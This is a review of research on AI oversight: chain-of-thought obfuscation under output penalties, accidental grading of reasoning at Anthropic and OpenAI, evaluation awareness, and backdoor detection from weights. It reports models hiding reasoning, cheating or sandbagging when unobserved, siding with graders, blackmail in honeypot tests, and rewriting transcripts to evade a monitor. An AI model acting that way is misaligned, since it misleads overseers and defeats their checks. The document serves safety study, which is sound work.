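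In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update is roughly

(T + P) × (change that makes this reasoning more likely) + (T + P) × (change that makes this answer more likely)

where T is the reward for the task and P is the penalty for unwanted content in the answer, a negative number. The penalty appears in the first term even though nobody has graded the reasoning. One remedy, "reward targeting", removes P from that term, so the reasoning gets credit only for the task. The other, "mind and face", has one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so the two share no weights.

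*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a summary of the research, describes experiments on three tasks in which the penalty applied only to the answers. The results were averaged over ten runs.

| Task | What the penalty discouraged in answers | What happened to the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B submits an answer that it can find only in the program that checks it | Mentioning that program | Mentions fell, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer | No loss of mentions, and reward stayed high |
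| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the derivative out in full | The full derivative disappeared | The full derivative mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Qwen3-4B answers questions using a hint that contains the answer | Mentioning the hint | Mentions fell sharply, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stayed common, but reward fell almost to zero |

The paper's abstract presents the remedies as improving both monitorability and performance, but they did so on only two of the three tasks. On the third, each remedy also reduced the reward when the researchers used it alone. The polynomial task isn't really a case of concealment, since one of the researchers agreed with a reader that the model had stopped writing out the derivative. Excluding that task, the remedies clearly succeeded on one task and clearly failed on the other.

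None of these tasks needs much written reasoning. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this point about an earlier version of the work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), which tested only one task. The later experiments test more tasks but don't resolve his concern about difficulty. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* accepts that models don't seem to hide reasoning they need to write out to succeed. The main risk is that models will leave out remarks they don't need to do the task well, such as where they got an answer.

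*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as another cause of reasoning becoming harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues also suspect that fixing only the training tasks their monitor flags puts slight pressure on the reasoning, although they have no evidence of an effect.

### Anthropic's accidents

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

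Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the steps down. In one mildly reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the exact wording. The test can't show whether the model had left something out of its written reasoning.

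Anthropic also describes how pressure on earlier models' reasoning could affect new models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the transcripts using a method that could see the reasoning. Training on transcripts filtered this way can select for reasoning that passes the filter, though nobody has measured how much of the effect remains in Mythos Preview.

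Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent accident. An earlier error had shown graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

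Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, argues that someone could easily have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were affected, that sample would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To catch that one, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

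Spillover from training on answers may be a bigger problem than the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of this spillover. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, and its safety case for Mythos Preview doesn't depend much on it.

Anthropic uses a separate monitor to look for reward hacking during training and keeps it out of the reward. A stress test supports that choice. When Mythos Preview had one chance to rewrite each transcript to make detection less likely, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's comments, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because training gives the model no such feedback.

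### OpenAI's accident

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect when reasoning was being graded, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. During training for some released models, the language models that scored answers could also see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts.

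OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. Its graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In several experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose. All but one exposed reasoning to graders in more samples than any released model's training had, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

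Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It gives about a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

The review illustrates the remaining doubt with a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader gave lower scores only to those. That would be 15 in every million attempts, too few to show up in a comparison of average scores. But if the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it may have, about 150 million of them would have been subject to this pressure. OpenAI hasn't published the real figure because it is commercially sensitive.

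OpenAI's measure might not detect such a change either. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 24 test environments in which a monitor tries to predict a known property of the model's behavior, such as whether it used a hint. The score is essentially the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A model that stopped mentioning one rare goal in situations the tests don't cover would get the same score as before.

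Redwood thinks that monitors would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do something harmful. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had a bad goal, and later models trained on its text could inherit the omission. Redwood also notes that its favorable verdict depends on trusting OpenAI. A reader who suspected the company of publishing results selectively wouldn't find the evidence convincing.

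### Can models control what they write?

If a model could change its reasoning at will, monitoring would be unreliable even without any pressure from training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at this. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was failing to comply, but kept failing. The research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of an instruction to think about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

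Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, while models that reasoned for longer had less. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models about a monitor increased their control only slightly.

This is good evidence that these models couldn't easily have deceived a monitor on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence against selection, which needs only a few attempts in which innocent-looking reasoning happens to come before a cheating answer. OpenAI acknowledges that direct pressure could make reasoning less revealing even if models have little control over it. Selection might also increase that control. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, one of the researchers hypothesizes that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had unusually high control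 because Anthropic had put pressure on its reasoning.

In 2025, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but newer results are less reassuring. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, as finding that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control, whereas the March study found that control fell. The effect may depend on the kind of training.

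The November study also found that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, some faster than the institute had expected.

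Much of this decline probably has nothing to do with audits. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps is less likely to write them, whether or not anyone reads them. As with malware scanners, a detector that gets worse over time isn't proof of selection. But the decline still removes a safeguard. If cheating on a hard task takes several written steps, it is hard for selection to produce cheating that doesn't show in the writing, and fewer tasks will require those steps as models improve.

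### Training reasoning to be more revealing

Under the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model scored higher whenever the monitor found nothing wrong. A developer could instead reward the model when the monitor is right. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried this as a comparison in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The model gained a point when the monitor's verdict on its reasoning matched the truth about its answer, and lost a point otherwise. A model that cheats then scores higher by admitting it than by hiding it. But the method requires knowing which answers involve cheating, and a developer who knew that could penalize the cheating directly.

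Their main proposal needs no such knowledge. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and each one receives a score based on

log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average P(answer | reasoning), over all 16 attempts]

If an answer has a probability of 80% given its own reasoning and 20% on average, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the answer is equally likely whatever the reasoning, the score is 0. A model that writes sensible mathematics and then submits an unrelated answer therefore tends to score badly.

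The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with flawed scoring that gave any negative number full marks. A monitor read the reasoning, and its verdict counted toward the reward. A Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaw and get past the monitor. Adding the new score to the reward reduced both the cheating and the misleading reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, then applied the method to three models whose training had made their reasoning less revealing. One had been trained to write shorter reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method restored most or all of the lost monitorability in each. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe behavior in models that had not lost monitorability.

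These results weaken the case for not grading reasoning at all, since the right kind of grading can apparently make it more useful. But the score is still only a proxy for what an auditor wants. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning must contain some information about the answer to be useful to a monitor, but that this isn't sufficient. A monitor can predict most of an answer from the reasoning and still learn nothing about the one property that matters. In principle, a model could also earn a high score by copying its answer into its reasoning, although the researchers didn't see this happen.

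*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards disclosure more directly. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a hint, that might sway the model, and a second model checks whether the answer followed the cue and whether the reasoning admitted this. The model gains 4 points for following the cue and admitting it, and loses 2 for following it silently or for claiming to follow it and then not doing so. It gets no points for ignoring the cue. On their own, these rewards favor a model that is swayed and admits it over one that isn't swayed, so a developer would need to reward good answers separately.

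Neither approach deals with the case Redwood described. A model that had stopped mentioning a goal would gain nothing by mentioning it again if the goal didn't affect its answers during training. The second approach also works only for influences that researchers thought to add to the question.

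## Do behavioral tests favor models that recognize tests?

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can earn the same score as one that behaves well everywhere. If developers keep retraining models until they pass, more models could therefore learn to recognize when they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 20% of risky situations otherwise. If it recognizes a share *r* of tests, the audit measures a misconduct rate of

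(1 − r) × 20%

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of risky situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, an audit will measure a misconduct rate of 2%. Retraining could cut that to 1% either by halving the underlying misconduct or by raising the share of tests the model recognizes to 95%. The audit score would be the same, but in ordinary use the first model would misbehave in 10% of risky situations and the second in 20%.

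A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never mention it unprompted, or it may mention the test and then act as it would have anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues showing that the ability to recognize a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

### Awareness rose in o3 without any alignment tests

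In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, on versions of the reasoning model o3. These versions were saved during reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. One test gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished.

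Over this stretch of training, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so alignment audits did not cause the rise.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it hasn't concluded that the task is a test. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and capability tests.

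In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the rise. Incentives mattered more. In another test, awareness rose during training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform, but not when a low score would block deployment.

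But capability training also uses graders, and thinking about what a grader will check can help a model earn reward on many kinds of task. So the o3 result rules out alignment audits as the cause, but it doesn't rule out selection during capability training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether o3's behavior came to depend on what it believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

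| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with whatever it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's preferences tended to influence the model more as training went on, while its response to differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more suggestible. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The released o3 may behave differently because it also went through safety training.

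This is good evidence that training can select for attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that such attention also makes test scores hard to interpret, because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval acts just like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

### What safety training changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last version of o3 from this stretch of training with the model that OpenAI released. The results differed widely between tests.

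| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model learning to behave well for the right reasons or learning to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader, because both would produce the same two numbers. A model that had only updated its guess about what the grader wants would also stop falsifying logs, and they suspect that training may produce this change more easily than better motives.

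The other two rows show that safety training didn't reliably remove the habit. On those tests, o3 still mentioned graders in more than half of its responses, so it probably hadn't learned a general rule against mentioning them, though it could have learned one for one kind of situation.

Penalizing metagaming directly would risk teaching models to conceal it. Baker and colleagues saw similar concealment when they penalized written reasoning about cheating. OpenAI is instead using models' written reasoning to check other methods of detecting metagaming, while models still write down their reasoning.

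### Training on situations like the test

When an audit reveals a fault, the obvious remedy is to train the model on similar situations. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models did badly on "honeypot" tests, fictional dilemmas that give a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model could threaten to expose an engineer's affair to stop him from shutting it down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered the average rate of misconduct on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material lowered it to about 1%.

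Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, even though the problem looked almost solved on the earlier evidence alone. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the one in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such dilemmas.

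Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations they wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant itself is never tempted and has no tools to misuse, so the conversations do not look much like the tests. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct on the honeypot tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the separate audit.

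The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct stayed at 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories were about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

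These results show that a score can improve much more than the behavior it is supposed to measure, but not that the narrowly trained model recognized tests. It may have learned only how to act in one kind of story. The separate audit is also a test, so a model that recognized both kinds of test would do well on both. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their audits don't cover.

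### How often do current models recognize tests?

Anthropic's highest recent figure for evaluation awareness is for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

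Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. A reader who learns that awareness affected 43% of transcripts still doesn't know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Other figures come from what models write. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that it mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models moved the other way, from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The research came from the lab Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that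 could recognize tests.

The drop at OpenAI could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol suspected fewer tests or that it wrote down fewer of its suspicions. In June, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

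Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared written and internal signs that models recognize tests. They fitted probes to six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, each probe separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's responses gave no written sign of awareness, and prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce one (the correlation never exceeded 0.19).

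The test questions came from published benchmarks and the conversations from real users, so the probes may have detected a difference in style rather than awareness of being tested. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the test-like signal in four of the models, some of them wrote more about being tested, so the signal has at least some connection with awareness.

Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

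### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

The most direct way to find out is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see how it behaves. Anthropic did this by weakening patterns in a Claude model's activations that distinguish tests from conversations, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misconduct, and the model also mentioned tests less often. Suppressing the others, or random patterns chosen for comparison, had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come from general damage to the model.

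The model's ordinary test scores therefore made it look somewhat better than it was. But even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, it misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without suppression. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain all of its improvement over Sonnet 4.5, unless much of that awareness survived the suppression.

Apollo Research found something similar in models from OpenAI. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehavior increased after the removal of passages in which a model reasoned about being in a test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya got mixed results when they adjusted o3's activations. On some tests, misconduct disappeared whether they pushed the model toward "test" or toward "deployment". They concluded that the distinction between a test and real use was probably not the one that affected this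 model's behavior.

Researchers can also do the reverse and tell a model that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI tried this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using AI agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's purpose had a large effect. Agents did better when the stated purpose was correct and worse when it was wrong.

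Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. A model might mistake a safety test for a test of whether it can finish the job, and ignore a warning it would otherwise have obeyed. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate of misconduct is always higher than the measured rate.

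One newer model does seem to cheat less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (Peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

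Peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from a few days' work on a single task, using a line chosen because it had looked the most revealing in earlier experiments. The line also hints at the test's purpose, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen found. Still, Fable 5.2's record elsewhere fits the idea that it behaves better in recognizable tests. It cheated in about 10% of attempts across Peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it did cheat on a standard programming task with a flawed grader, and overall it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5.

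### Capability, artificial tests or selection?

More capable models may simply be better at noticing tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) in which this ability grew with model size. The ability also seems to develop without audits. Heidari and colleagues examined the open model Olmo 3 at several stages of training and found that it already distinguished tests from conversations after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text. The distinction became clearer when the model learned to imitate good responses, then stayed about the same.

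But a model's ability to identify tests doesn't determine how often it mentions them. During the training in which o3's mentions of alignment tests rose tenfold, its ability to identify tests when asked did not improve significantly. Among the six models that Heidari and colleagues compared, the largest mentioned tests the least.

The tests are also easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested with several kinds of material. They also had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test or a real user. Their "simulated deployment" uses real conversations, as described below.

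| Material | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

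GPT-5.2 could identify essentially every conventional test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Keeping a test private made little difference, since GPT-5.2 also identified about 99% of the transcripts from two of OpenAI's unpublished tests. The model was the same throughout, so only the material can explain the gap between tests and real use. But artificial tests cannot explain the rise in o3, because the tests stayed the same while the model changed.

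That leaves selection, which may come from capability training or from alignment audits. The evidence for capability training is fairly strong, because Højmark and colleagues found that a model's preference for the grader's wishes grew during a single training run. They also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its scoring raised the effect of its beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

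There is less evidence that alignment audits do the same. As Hobbhahn understands it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came mostly from its alignment training, whereas o3's came from capability training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that were trained on dilemmas modeled on the honeypot tests. This is what one would expect if training a model to pass an audit also taught it to recognize the audit.

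Familiarity alone could also explain the recognition, since a model that has read thousands of staged dilemmas will probably get better at spotting them even if doing so never earns it any reward. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same dilemmas, reward only one of them for good behavior, and compare how often each recognizes new tests. We can't tell from the rising figures for Claude which explanation is right, because Anthropic changes a model's capabilities, data and training methods all at once.

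Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that selection could grow stronger if developers routinely turn the misbehavior they catch in real use into new tests and train until models pass them.

### Making tests look like real use

A model can't act on evaluation awareness if the test contains no sign that it is a test. Williams and colleagues built such a test from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response, and an automated grader checked it for misconduct.

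As the table shows, GPT-5.2 showed about as little test awareness in this simulated deployment as in real use. It mentioned alignment tests in its reasoning thousands of times less often than in the tests for scheming. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of simulating deployment, because most ordinary conversations contain nothing that would make a model think about its alignment.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation predicts what a model will do after release, making predictions for GPT-5.4 and looking back at earlier releases. For types of misconduct that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

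It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It underestimated one kind of misconduct, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors apparently came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

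Agents are harder to simulate because their actions affect files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the audit is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the simulator lacked the extra information, that figure fell to 11.6%.

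Outside auditors can't normally use a company's private conversations, but the public WildChat collection was a moderately good substitute. Estimates based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Another option is to reduce what models know about the tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training text. Cam acknowledges that the case so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, and experiments are under way. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest a limit to this approach, since a model can recognize an exam question without inside knowledge of the test.

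Realistic tests also cover only what users already do. If a model would misbehave in one conversation in a million, a sample of 300,000 has about a 26% chance of including even one case. The situations that worry developers most, such as a chance to sabotage safety research, may be even rarer, and an older model's conversations may not include them at all. Developers still have to write tests for these situations by hand, and Williams and colleagues keep conventional tests for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In November, the company agreed to let researchers from the nonprofit Transluce work in its offices for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their task as assessing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception,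 manipulation and reward hacking.

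## Does inspecting the weights avoid the problem?

Reading a model's weights has an advantage over testing its behavior. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, but its weights are the same whether or not anyone is reading them. An auditor who only reads the weights never runs the model, so there is no test for it to detect.

Inspecting the weights doesn't remove the blind spot. Every method reduces billions of weights to a much smaller set of features, and a fault that doesn't show up in those features goes undetected. Many methods that require access to the weights also run the model on some text, so their results depend on which text is used, just as they do with probes.

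### Many sets of weights, one behavior

Each layer of a neural network consists of units called neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves many weights to new positions but leaves every output the same. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the layers of large models have thousands of neurons. A weight-by-weight comparison can therefore show large differences between two models that behave identically.

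Researchers had to deal with this in TrojAI, a program to find backdoors in AI models. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the program from 2020. Teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that can sort each block of weights by size, so that the order of the neurons no longer matters.

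In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognize traffic signs. But sorting also discards each weight's original position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of models that had probably started from the same pretrained weights.

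Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for some training methods, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect, even with full access to the weights. Like Cohen's result on viruses, this concerns what someone could build on purpose, and it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a backdoor by accident.

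### Classifiers trained on clean and tampered models

In one approach, researchers train a few hundred models, tamper with some of them, and calculate the same statistics for each, such as the average and largest weight in every layer. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell the tampered models from the rest, and apply it to the suspect model.

Inspecting a small part of the model is sometimes enough to detect a backdoor. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked only at the last layer of image classifiers. The weights for the category the attacker wanted the model to choose stood out from those for the others.

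In TrojAI, a classifier based on weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on models that detect malware, but only 0.72 in a third. On models that locate objects in images, it scored 0.75, and the detector that worked directly on individual weights never got above 0.56. The best detector from another team reached 0.93 on the same models, so they did contain signs of tampering that the individual-weight detector could not use.

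These classifiers can also learn coincidences. Suppose an auditor has five clean models and five tampered ones. A weight unrelated to the tampering has a 1 in 126 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 8,000 out of a million such weights will do so by luck. With a few hundred models, perfect coincidences become extremely rare, but weaker ones can still mislead a classifier that examines millions of weights. Reese and colleagues found that TrojAI detectors of various kinds often did better on the models used to develop them than on new ones.

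Detection also became harder as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A larger model can spread a change more thinly across its weights. It also gives the classifier more features to overfit, so size itself may not explain the whole decline.

A more basic limitation is that auditors must know in advance which behavior to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reaches this conclusion after reviewing detectors for backdoors, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. Most of these detectors also need labeled examples of the behavior, so a classifier trained on known backdoors may be of little use against a fault that nobody has anticipated.

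### Searches for hidden triggers

In a trigger search, the auditor picks an output that an attacker might want, starts with a random phrase or image patch, and repeatedly adjusts it to make that output more likely. If a short phrase reliably produces the output regardless of the rest of the input, the model probably has a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. In a round on language models, two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00. But the backdoors in that round had to work at least 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference, typically lowering AUC by less than 0.05.

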